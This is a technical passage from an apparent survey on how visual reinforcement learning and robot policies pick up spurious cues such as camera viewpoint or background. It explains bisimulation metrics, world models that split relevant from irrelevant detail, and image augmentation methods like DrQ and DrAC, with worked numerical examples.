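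They attribute this to how the data came together. Each sub-dataset shows a narrow range of tasks from a narrow range of viewpoints, and the sub-datasets barely overlap. For two sub-datasets with no overlap, they measure how closely the task $u$ and the viewpoint $v$ are related by

$$\overline{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, $C = 0$ and the measure is 1, its maximum. With two equally likely tasks and two viewpoints in each, it falls to 0.5. The viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an image came from, but it now leaves two possible tasks instead of one. Only overlap between the sub-datasets removes the cue itself.

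A real-robot experiment by Xing and colleagues supports this. They fine-tuned π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, on one object from one viewpoint and a second object from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and stopped the model from doing the wrong task, even though the first two objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each. In simulation, however, adding variety by going from 2 to 10 viewpoints reduced success to zero when each task had its own viewpoint.

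Other cues come from the robot's body and its surroundings. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) found that policies relied too heavily on readings of the robot's own position. Removing these readings raised average success from 0% to 85% when heights changed and from 6% to 64% when horizontal positions changed. This worked with wrist cameras that showed everything the task required. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In training, a white background usually went with horizontal pulling, and the robot often pulled horizontally in front of one even when this made the upper book fall. Tracing the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalancing the data raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

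Changing the training method can help when new data are unavailable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. An encoder first learns to give a video clip the same code before and after artificial changes in viewpoint, background or image quality. The policy then learns to predict the code of the near future and acts on that prediction. When viewpoints were swapped between tasks, the method raised success from 0% to 58% and lowered the score for following the viewpoint from 0.73 to 0.05. On a broader set of visual changes, it averaged 69.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best competing model. Most of that advantage came from camera changes and image noise, while the competitor did better with new lighting and backgrounds.

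*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the policy rely on the instruction. During training, a classifier predicts the task from the image features alone, and the image-processing part of the network learns to make this difficult. The table gives percentages, averaged over three seeds, for simulations with swapped viewpoints.

| Model | Success, ordinary training | Success, with the classifier | Followed the viewpoint, ordinary training | Followed the viewpoint, with the classifier |
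|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 | 100 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 99 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 28 |

All four models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a policy follows the cue. SmolVLA rarely succeeded after ordinary training but never attempted the wrong task, so its problem was a loss of capability. The average for π0.5 hides one seed that still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time, and its success in the training conditions fell from 66% to 45%.

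These results are probably optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the classifier's influence for each model partly by its success with swapped viewpoints. A developer who has only the training conditions could not do this, and the researchers say that no reliable alternative has been found yet. The method also does not make the representation invariant, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. The researchers think that these features change so much during training that the instruction becomes the easier signal to learn from. The instruction and the viewpoint identify the task equally well in the demonstrations, and the policy learns to follow the instruction because the researchers chose it and designed the training accordingly.

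## State representations that keep only what affects reward

Gerigk and colleagues had to decide in advance which information to remove from the image features. A more general approach uses the reward to determine what to remove, as MISA does when it groups observations by bisimulation.

Bisimulation is all or nothing. A difference of 0.001 in reward is enough to put two states in separate groups. A bisimulation metric instead measures how differently two states behave. For a fixed policy $\pi$, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, write it as

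$$d_\pi(s_i, s_j) = |r_i^\pi - r_j^\pi| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\pi)\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_i),\, P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_j)\big)$$

Here $r_i^\pi$ is the expected reward in state $s_i$, and $P^\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)$ is the distribution of the next state. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing the possible next states of $s_i$ with those of $s_j$. Because $d_\pi$ appears on both sides, we can compute it by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

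Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 at every step and another gives 0, and each leads only back to itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance between them satisfies $d = 1 + 0.99d$, so $d = 100$, which is also the difference between their values. In general, the distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their values, so states that are close together have similar values.

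If the robot acts the same way in two images of dirty plates, one with blue wallpaper and one with yellow, it gets the same reward and reaches the same hidden states. The distance between the images starts at 0 and stays at 0 in every round of the calculation.

An older version of the metric takes the largest difference over all actions instead of following a policy. It puts the two kitchens at distance 0 whatever policy the robot follows, but finding the maximum is impractical when actions are continuous. Some definitions multiply the reward difference by $1-c$ and the distance between next states by $c$. With $c = 0.99$, the two self-looping states are then 1 apart instead of 100.

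### Training an encoder to match the metric

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which builds the metric into an image encoder $\phi$. Training adjusts the encoder until the distance between the codes $z$ of two images matches the bisimulation distance between the two states. For a pair of stored transitions, the loss is

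$$J(\phi) = \Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

$\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next code as a normal distribution. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for normal distributions. The bars mark codes that the update treats as fixed, so it changes only the first term.

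Suppose the codes for two images are 3 apart, the images' rewards are 1 and 0, and their predicted next codes are 4 apart. The target distance is $1 + 0.99 \times 4 = 4.96$, so the update pushes the codes further apart. If two images have the same reward and the same predicted next code, the target is 0 and the update pulls their codes together.

A DBC agent stores its experience as it acts. In each round of training, it draws a batch of transitions, pairs it with a shuffled copy, and updates the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and also uses the critic's error to update the encoder. Unlike the MISA network, DBC does not reconstruct images, so it has no separate encoding of the background. It also needs no labels showing which environment a transition came from.

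Zhang and colleagues bound the error that comes from treating nearby states as one. If the method merges states within a distance $\epsilon$ and the encoder's distances are wrong by at most $\mathcal{L}$, then

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(\phi(s))| \le \frac{2\epsilon + 2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. With $\gamma = c = 0.99$, the denominator is 0.0001. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, and the weighted distances in this bound are at most 1. Guaranteeing a value error of no more than 1 would require $\epsilon + \mathcal{L}$ to be at most 0.00005. The bound shows that a perfect encoder loses nothing, but it says little about a trained one, especially since it depends on a worst-case error, as MISA's bound does.

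### Tests with moving backgrounds

The main experiments used nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles or natural video. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. DBC performed about as well with the circles as without them, while the other methods began to get worse. With natural video, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent with the circles and tested it on video, and they take the result as evidence that the encoder ignores backgrounds of any kind.

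The next experiment used a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, where clouds, shadows and the colour of other cars don't affect how to drive. After 100,000 training steps, DBC drove 179 metres on average. SAC, which learned directly from the images, averaged 123 metres. DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next code but doesn't use a metric, averaged 107. DeepMDP's crashes were less severe than DBC's, with an average intensity of 1,958 against 2,673. The experiment used only three seeds.

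### World models that separate relevant from irrelevant detail

A world model is a learned simulator that an agent can use for planning or practice. Many world models learn by reconstructing images, so they have to store details that don't matter to the task, such as wallpaper, along with the objects that do, such as plates to be stacked. One solution is to split the model into two parts and have the agent choose its actions using only the part relevant to reward.

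*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) describes such a method, TIA, in which a task model and a distractor model jointly reconstruct the image. *AD3* (2024), which presents a rival method, describes two further losses in TIA. One is an adversarial loss that removes information about the reward from the distractor code. The other trains an extra decoder to reconstruct the whole image from the distractor code alone, to keep the task model from storing everything. The task code should therefore keep the dirt on the plates, while the wallpaper goes into the distractor code. The division also depends on how objects interact. An object that only passes in front of the robot can go into the distractor model, but one that collides with the robot belongs in the task model.

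TIA outperformed earlier model-based methods on two standard benchmarks. But its extra decoder relies on the relevant part of the image being small, as it is when a video fills most of the screen. If the distraction is a second copy of the robot, the relevant and distracting parts are about the same size. *AD3* reports that TIA fails in such cases and that its two codes can swap roles.

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) divides information by whether the agent can control it as well as by whether it affects reward. The aim is to keep only what is both controllable and relevant:

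| | Affects reward | Doesn't affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can control it | Dirty plates: keep | A radio that the robot can switch on: discard |
| Agent can't control it | A bonus paid whenever the sun shines: discard | Wallpaper: discard |

The robot can ignore the sunshine because the sunshine bonus is added to whatever it earns by washing. A driver can't control a traffic light, but the light has to stay in the part that the model keeps because its colour affects whether driving on earns a reward. The model learns to reconstruct images and rewards from all the parts, and the loss penalizes information more heavily in the kept part than elsewhere.

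*RePo* (Zhu, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2023) drops image reconstruction. It trains its code to predict rewards, while limiting how much the code can take from each new image beyond what the model could already predict from the previous code and action. Frames of an unrelated video are hard to predict and don't help predict reward, so training favors leaving them out of the code.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) combines a world model with a bisimulation metric. Its first encoder learns to predict future codes and typically retains some nuisance features. A second encoder compresses these codes into smaller ones whose distances from each other match the metric, and the agent plans with the smaller codes.

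### Collapse when rewards are rare

All of these methods need rewards to identify what is relevant. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* suggests that TIA may do worse when rewards are very sparse. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the metric's definition limits the distance between any two states to at most the largest difference in expected reward under the current policy, divided by $1-\gamma$. If the agent hasn't found any reward yet, every distance is 0, and a perfectly trained encoder maps all states to the same code. The policy then can't tell the states apart, which makes the first reward harder to find.

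Rare rewards cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 in one state out of every 1,000 it visits and 0 in the rest. Two states drawn at random then differ in reward by about 0.002 on average. If transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states is 100 times that, or about 0.2, although distances could reach 100.

Codes can also move apart without limit. If the dynamics model predicts next codes that are always 1.1 times as far apart as the current ones, each target distance is at least $0.99 \times 1.1 = 1.089$ times the current distance, so the codes keep spreading. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by capping the length of each code, using the largest distance that the range of rewards allows.

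To prevent collapse, they give the agent a bonus for reaching states that its model predicts badly. They also train a network to predict the agent's action from two successive codes, so the codes have to retain whatever the agent's actions change, even when reward is absent. This training doesn't make the codes retain a traffic light, because the agent's actions don't affect it.

They tested these changes on CartPole after shrinking the range of pole angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual size. DBC struggled even without distractions. SAC solved that version but failed once the observation contained enough irrelevant random numbers, whereas capped codes with the exploration bonus still worked. On MountainCar, every method without the bonus stayed near zero reward, and DBC with the bonus but no cap was too unstable to solve the task. On a sparse pole-balancing task with video backgrounds,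 ordinary DBC made no progress.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the observed rewards in the bisimulation metric with predicted ones. It proves that the average distance between states then stays above zero even where the true reward is always zero, which rules out a complete collapse. But the proof assumes that the reward predictor makes random errors, and distances produced by such errors need not reflect anything useful about the states.

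### What the representation loses and which cues it keeps

A representation that fits one reward closely can be useless for another. An exact bisimulation metric keeps the variables that causally affect the reward, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to transfer only to tasks that depend on some or all of these variables. They trained an encoder on walking, froze it, and successfully trained new policies for standing and running on it. They wouldn't expect the same encoder to work for picking up objects, because objects don't affect a reward for walking. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information like this could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

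The opposite problem is a cue that remains because it predicts reward. In the earlier example, the lamp is on exactly when the dishes are dirty. An encoder that records only the lamp gives the right distance for every pair of training states, as does one that records only the dirt, so the metric does not favor either. TIA's adversarial loss worsens the problem by pushing anything that predicts reward out of the distractor code, which leaves the lamp in the part that the agent acts on.

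The encoder could more easily learn to ignore the lamp if the lamp sometimes failed. The agent would then see dirty dishes with the lamp off and find that washing them earned the same reward, so matching the metric would require the encoder to represent dirty dishes the same way whether the lamp was on or off. In CoinRun, the exact metric over all conceivable levels would separate an end wall with a coin from one without, since only the wall with a coin leads to reward. Ordinary training never shows the agent an end wall without a coin, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the encoder would represent one.

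Because the metric depends on the policy, it can keep a feature that has nothing to do with reward. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step and get $1/0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both choices have a discounted return of 1, so a policy that takes the reward immediately in a blue kitchen and waits in a yellow one is optimal. But the immediate rewards differ by 1, and the discounted rewards one step later differ by another 1, so the metric assigns a distance of 2 between images of the same hidden state in the two kitchens.

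Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, use a similar argument to show that the policy-dependent metric may fail to remove distractions even when the policy is optimal. They also prove that the metric does remove distractions if the policy already ignores them. DBC is therefore partly circular, because it uses the metric to stop the policy from depending on distractions.

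### Whether the metric produces the gains

DBC and its successors combine the metric with several other losses, so a good score doesn't show that the metric helped. Luo and colleagues compared five metric-based methods with plain SAC and DeepMDP on 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images. They varied the kind and amount of distraction, which gave 370 configurations in total.

Besides the return, they measured how well each encoder ignores distractions:

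$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}$$

Pos is the average distance between the codes of two observations that show the same relevant state with different distractions. Neg is the average distance between the codes of two observations drawn at random. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, the denoising factor is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect encoder.

DBC consistently did worst of the seven methods. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task, although neither uses a metric. SimSR was the best method on most tasks with numerical observations, but much of its success came from two components other than its metric: a loss for predicting the next code and a step that scales every code to the same length. When Luo and colleagues added a similar normalization step to DeepMDP, it did about as well as SimSR. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 on four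 of the tasks, with random noise added to the observations.

| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalized | SimSR | DBC, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 761 | 343 |
| Quadruped, run | 381 | 891 | 847 | 291 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 168 | 926 | 885 | 96 |
| Hopper, hop | 31 | 195 | 234 | 6 |

RAP, another metric-based method, did best on most image tasks. But Luo and colleagues ran it with its published settings and note that one of those settings almost disables metric learning.

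They also trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data from a SAC agent that never used this encoder. It learned to ignore some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained to predict its own next encoding. Adding the metric loss to that prediction loss generally did not help. These results are the most direct evidence that the metric contributes little, because the agent's behaviour was the same in every comparison.

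Part of the explanation may be that practical methods only approximate the metric. MICo, one of the five, pairs next states at random instead of finding the best pairing. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. Random pairing matches a good outcome with a bad one half the time, so the distance from this state to itself is $0.99 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 49.5$, when it should be 0. The methods also use rewards from data collected by earlier versions of the policy, although the metric refers to the current policy.

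The study also casts doubt on the usual tests, because the greyscale video backgrounds used in most earlier work were hardly more difficult than plain ones for SAC and DeepMDP. Static images were harder to generalize from than video. All the methods struggled when tested on new images, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in a background that never changes. Their results come from simulated control tasks with a single underlying algorithm, so a metric might still help elsewhere. They cite an earlier comparison by Tomar and colleagues, which included Atari games and also found that predicting rewards and future codes worked better than DBC.

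### How the learning objective shapes what a network ignores

Networks can also become invariant without a loss term for invariance. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, on a maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal. DQN learns the value of each action and picks the best one, while PPO adjusts the policy directly. The two networks had the same architecture up to their output layers, and both solved the maze.

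Some positions in the maze are equivalent once the actions are relabelled, such as two mirror-image junctions where left in one corresponds to right in the other. Bisimulation treats these junctions as different because the same action has different results in each. The MDP homomorphism, a broader notion, allows the relabelling and treats them as the same. Halvagal and colleagues measured how similarly each network represented such pairs, and also pairs of positions that require the same action but are not otherwise equivalent.

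DQN learned similar representations for equivalent positions, while PPO learned them for positions with the same best action. Overlap between these groupings doesn't explain the difference, since only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are also equivalent. A third algorithm, Deep SARSA, was trained to test whether the difference came from how the algorithms collect data. It learns values like DQN but collects data with its current policy like PPO. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective is the main cause.

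Equivalent positions in this maze also have the same value, so DQN may have grouped them by value without representing the symmetry itself. In CartPole and Pong, only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than average, though the effect was weaker in Pong.

These groupings affect what a network can reuse. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), then on another. Over the first 20 million steps, earlier training usually helped DQN but mostly made no difference to PPO or held it back. The clear exception was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes and DQN did badly. The comparison used three seeds, and the researchers describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. Training PPO with an added loss for symmetry would be a more direct test.

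The researchers also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a written description of the maze. Positions with the same best action had similar representations no matter how they described the maze. Equivalent positions had more similar representations than other positions at the same depth only when the description drew the maze as a tree, not when it listed the connections between junctions.

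Grouping states by value or by action does not depend on why a state is valuable or why an action is right, so a network that groups them either way can recognize a valuable state by its lamp.

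## Image augmentation as a source of invariance

The methods so far have to learn which details to ignore. A designer who already knows that wallpaper is irrelevant can specify this through image augmentation. The training program alters images from the agent's experience, for instance by shifting or recolouring them, but keeps the recorded actions and rewards. For the dishwashing robot, it could repaint the blue wallpaper in many colours, so the robot would not need a second kitchen to learn to ignore the colour. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes augmentation as a way of putting human prior knowledge into the data.

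The designer is asserting that the altered image deserves the same values and actions as the original. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, write this condition as

$$Q(s,a) = Q(f(s,\nu),a) \quad \text{for all } s, a, \nu$$

where $f$ is the transformation and $\nu$ its random setting, such as the direction of a shift. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a matching condition for the policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid f(s,\nu))$. They also note that applying two valid transformations in a row must give another valid one. Small shifts therefore meet the condition only approximately, since enough of them in a row would push the sink out of the picture.

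The agent never acts on an altered image, so the environment gives no reward that could show an assumed invariance is false. The designer therefore has to choose alterations for which the invariance holds.

### How DrQ uses shifted images

Kostrikov and colleagues' Data-regularized Q (DrQ) adds three steps to an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. They combined it with SAC, which overfitted badly when learning from images. In their tests, SAC did worse as the image encoder grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters.

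The first step is a random shift. The algorithm pads each 84 × 84 pixel image with 4 pixels on every side by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out a random 84 × 84 window, which gives 81 possible positions. It draws a new shift whenever it reuses a stored transition. All the frames in one observation get the same shift, because otherwise a stationary object would appear to move. With this step alone, encoders of every size performed about equally well.

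The second step averages the critic's target, the number that the critic learns to predict, over $K$ shifted copies of the next image $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s', \nu'_k),\, a'_k\big), \qquad a'_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid f(s', \nu'_k))$$

The third step averages the critic's error over $M$ shifted copies of the current image:

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(Q(f(s, \nu_m), a) - y\big)^2$$

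Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the critic values two shifted copies of the next image at 9 and 11. The average is 10, so the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$. With a single copy, the target would be 9.91 or 11.89, depending on the shift. If the critic values two copies of the current image at 10 and 12, the update pulls both towards 10.9, and therefore towards each other.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested DrQ with $K = M = 2$ on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, where the highest possible score is 1,000. After 100,000 steps, DrQ averaged 688 across the six tasks. CURL, which trains its encoder to match different crops of the same image, averaged 552, and SAC with direct access to the simulator's state averaged 699.

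They also added augmentation to a DQN agent on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of training per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the median score rose from 0.058 to 0.268, and scores improved in 24 of the games. This version used $K = M = 1$, which involves no averaging, so the gain came from the altered images.

### Faster learning and robustness to new environments

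*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduces RAD, which alters the input images and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. RAD is equivalent to DrQ with $K = M = 1$, apart from the choice of transformation and settings. After 500,000 steps on Walker Walk, SAC scored 42 when trained on ordinary images and 918 when trained on randomly cropped ones. Cropping hides the edges of an image and moves its contents, so Laskin and colleagues tested the two effects separately and found that moving the contents produced nearly all the benefit.

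These Control Suite scores come from the training environment, so they show that augmentation lets an agent learn from less experience, but not that the agent can cope with a new environment. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) measured both effects on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a red mark. With shifts alone, DrQ succeeded 100% of the time in training and 60% in environments with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Adding random convolution, a random filter that changes the colours of the whole image, lowered success in training to 59% but raised success in the new environments to 77%.

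Which augmentation improves robustness depends on what changes between environments. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of BigFish, a Procgen game. Cropping raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7, while colour jitter, which randomly changes hue, saturation and brightness, lowered it to 1.5. Cropping with only 100 levels gave 5.4, still higher than the 4.3 from 200 levels without augmentation. But on a version of CoinRun whose test levels had unseen visual themes, colour jitter and random convolution helped more than cropping. On Jumper with 200 levels, no augmentation beat the 6.0 scored by the ordinary agent. Laskin and colleagues explain that Jumper requires generalizing to new map layouts, and that changing the appearance of old layouts does little to teach this.

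### Why altered inputs can disrupt learning

PPO, the algorithm Laskin and colleagues used on Procgen, reuses experience that a slightly older policy collected. It corrects for the difference by weighting each action by the ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, which is 1 before the first update. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that augmenting the inputs changes this to

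$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the policy goes right with probability 0.8 on the original image and 0.2 on the recoloured one. The ratio is then 0.25 before the policy has changed, so PPO gives the action a quarter of its proper weight. Using the recoloured image in the denominator as well doesn't solve the problem, because the agent chose its action after seeing the original.

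Their method, DrAC, computes PPO's usual objective from the original images and uses the altered ones only in two penalties:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r \Big( \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s,\nu))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2 \Big)$$

The first penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are equal. It trains the actor to choose the same actions for both images, and the second penalty trains the critic to give both images the same value. The updates treat the outputs for the original image as fixed, so training moves the outputs for the altered image towards them.

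A critic such as SAC's has a different problem, because its targets depend on its own estimates. Hansen and colleagues found that DrQ agents trained with shifts gave quite different values to the same image after a random convolution or overlay (blending in an unrelated picture). Suppose that, in the earlier example, random convolution makes the critic value the next image at 4 one time and 16 another. The target is then 4.96 the first time and 16.84 the second, and these errors carry into later targets. Training only on altered images can also make the critic's estimates for ordinary images worse.

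Their method, SVEA, alters only the current image and trains on the original alongside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \beta\big(Q(f(s,\nu),a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

The target $y$ comes from the unaltered next image, so it stays at 10.9 in the example. Both weights are 0.5. The actor trains only on unaltered images, and its robustness comes from the encoder it shares with the critic. In the experiments, "unaltered" images still had small random shifts.

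SVEA and DrAC treat the critic in similar ways. Hu and colleagues consider a penalty that pulls the altered image's value towards the target instead of towards the original image's value. They prove that adding this penalty is equivalent to augmenting the inputs directly but showing the original image more often. SVEA's loss has this form. For the actor, they show that altered inputs encourage an invariant policy only once the critic is invariant, so they recommend an explicit penalty like DrAC's. A later method, in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also augments the actor's inputs but keeps the critic's target unaltered.

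### Results on new levels, colours and backgrounds

Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. The table gives average scores over all 16 games and 10 seeds, as a percentage of PPO's score.

| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAD | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, value penalty only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
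| DrAC, both penalties | 119.6 | 138.1 |

DrAC's lead over RAD on test levels is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, which is about 10. The two differ more clearly under drastic augmentations such as greyscale images or random convolution, with which RAD did much worse than plain PPO on Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, while DrAC did as well as PPO or better. The researchers picked the best augmentation for each game by its score on the test levels, so every row except PPO's somewhat overstates performance.

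They then replaced the backgrounds of training levels and measured how much the action probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that chooses its augmentation automatically. The penalties therefore reduced the agent's dependence on the background but did not remove it.

To test SVEA, Hansen and colleagues kept the Control Suite tasks the same but changed the colours or put natural video behind the simulated body. The figures below are averages of their scores over five tasks. SODA, an earlier method, uses altered images only in a separate task that trains the encoder.

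| Method | Augmentation besides shifts or crops | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | None | 603 | 578 |
| SODA | Random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | Random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA | Random overlay | 889 | 848 |

The choice of augmentation often mattered more than the choice of method. Random convolution worked well for new colours but less well for video. Overlay worked for both, probably because blending in a picture resembles changing the background. On the robot arm, SVEA with random convolution reached the mark 100% of the time in training and 89% in new environments, so it avoided most of the trade-off seen with DrQ. Pushing a cube to the mark remained difficult, with 72% success in training and 48% in new environments.

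### When the asserted invariance is false

Mirroring an image is harmless when a network has to recognize a cat, but Raileanu and colleagues note that it reverses the rewards for moving left and right. Suppose a target lies to the right of the agent, and moving right is worth 10 while moving left is worth 0. Mirroring the image puts the target on the left. If the recorded action stays the same, the critic learns that moving right is still worth 10, when it is actually worth 0. A critic trained on equal numbers of real and mirrored images with the target on the left estimates a value of 5 for each action, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

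In CoinRun, the same mistake would be harder to notice. The coin is always to the right in training, so the mirrored images never conflict with real ones. The agent would learn to go right even when the coin is on the left, and its training score would not drop. Swapping the left and right actions along with the image makes the augmentation valid if the game's physics are symmetric. This would also stop the agent from always going right, but not from heading for the wall, because the coin is still next to the wall in the mirrored image.

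Colour jitter fails when colour marks the goal. Suppose a robot faces a red mark and a cyan mark, one on each side, and earns a reward of 1 for going to the red mark and 0 for going to the cyan one. Turning every hue halfway around the colour wheel swaps the two colours. The altered image is then identical to a real image with the marks in swapped positions, where the opposite action is correct. If half of the altered images have swapped colours and the critic trains only on altered images, it learns a value of 0.5 for both actions. If it trains on equal numbers of original and altered images, as SVEA does, it learns 0.75 for the correct action and 0.25 for the wrong one, so the robot still chooses correctly even though the values are wrong.

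Hansen and colleagues' robot arm also had to find a red mark, and SVEA learned the task even though random convolution changed the mark's colour. There was only one mark, so the agent could probably recognize it by its contrast with the surroundings.

### Choosing an augmentation automatically

The best augmentation is hard to guess from a game's appearance. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but Raileanu and colleagues found that colour jitter worked best on the first and random convolution on the second. They therefore treat the choice as a bandit problem, where an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and learns which one pays best. Before update $t$, their method, UCB-DrAC, picks the augmentation $f$ that maximizes

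$$\bar{R}_t(f) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}$$

$\bar{R}_t(f)$ is the average return after the last 10 updates that used $f$, and $N_t(f)$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked $f$. The second term favours rarely picked augmentations. With $c = 0.1$ and $t = 100$, an augmentation picked 4 times gets a bonus of 0.11, and one picked 50 times gets 0.03.

UCB-DrAC scored 139.7% of PPO's result on test levels, about the same as DrAC with the augmentation chosen on those levels. Always cropping scored 132.7%, so most of the gain was available without a search, while choosing augmentations at random scored only 103.4%. The search can also take a long time to settle, as on Ninja, where it settled on colour jitter only after 15 million of the 25 million training steps.

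The bandit selects augmentations by their training return, so it can reject one that makes the training levels harder to learn. This criterion does not rule out the faulty mirroring in CoinRun, which does not lower the training return.

### Augmentation with generated images

Recent work uses image generators to make more realistic changes. *VIGOR* (2026) describes DG2A, which alters observations with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, guided by saliency maps that mark the important parts of an image. If such a map comes from an agent that already relies on a lamp, it will mark the lamp as important, and an augmentation that preserves the marked parts will preserve the lamp too. Maps drawn by people avoid this problem. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) includes VISARL, a method that uses human-drawn maps, among its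 baselines. The paper's own agents still train with random overlay and random convolution, each chosen half the time.

In imitation learning, researchers have used image generators to put new backgrounds behind demonstrations. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) also alters the objects that matter for the task, using domain knowledge to decide how. Altering these objects can remove cues in their appearance that a new background would leave in place, but a mistake in altering them is more likely to change the correct action than a mistake in the background.

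More variation isn't always useful. In one robot experiment, *ExoGS* (2026) found that varying the objects' poses added little because the original data already contained many poses. *DeGuV* (2025) warns that augmentation makes training less efficient by increasing the number of distinct images an agent has to learn from. Augmentations also have to suit the sensor. For a humanoid robot that walks using a depth camera, *Now You See That* (2026) recommends imitating the camera's errors, such as distortion and noise that depends on distance.

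### Whether pretrained encoders make augmentation unnecessary

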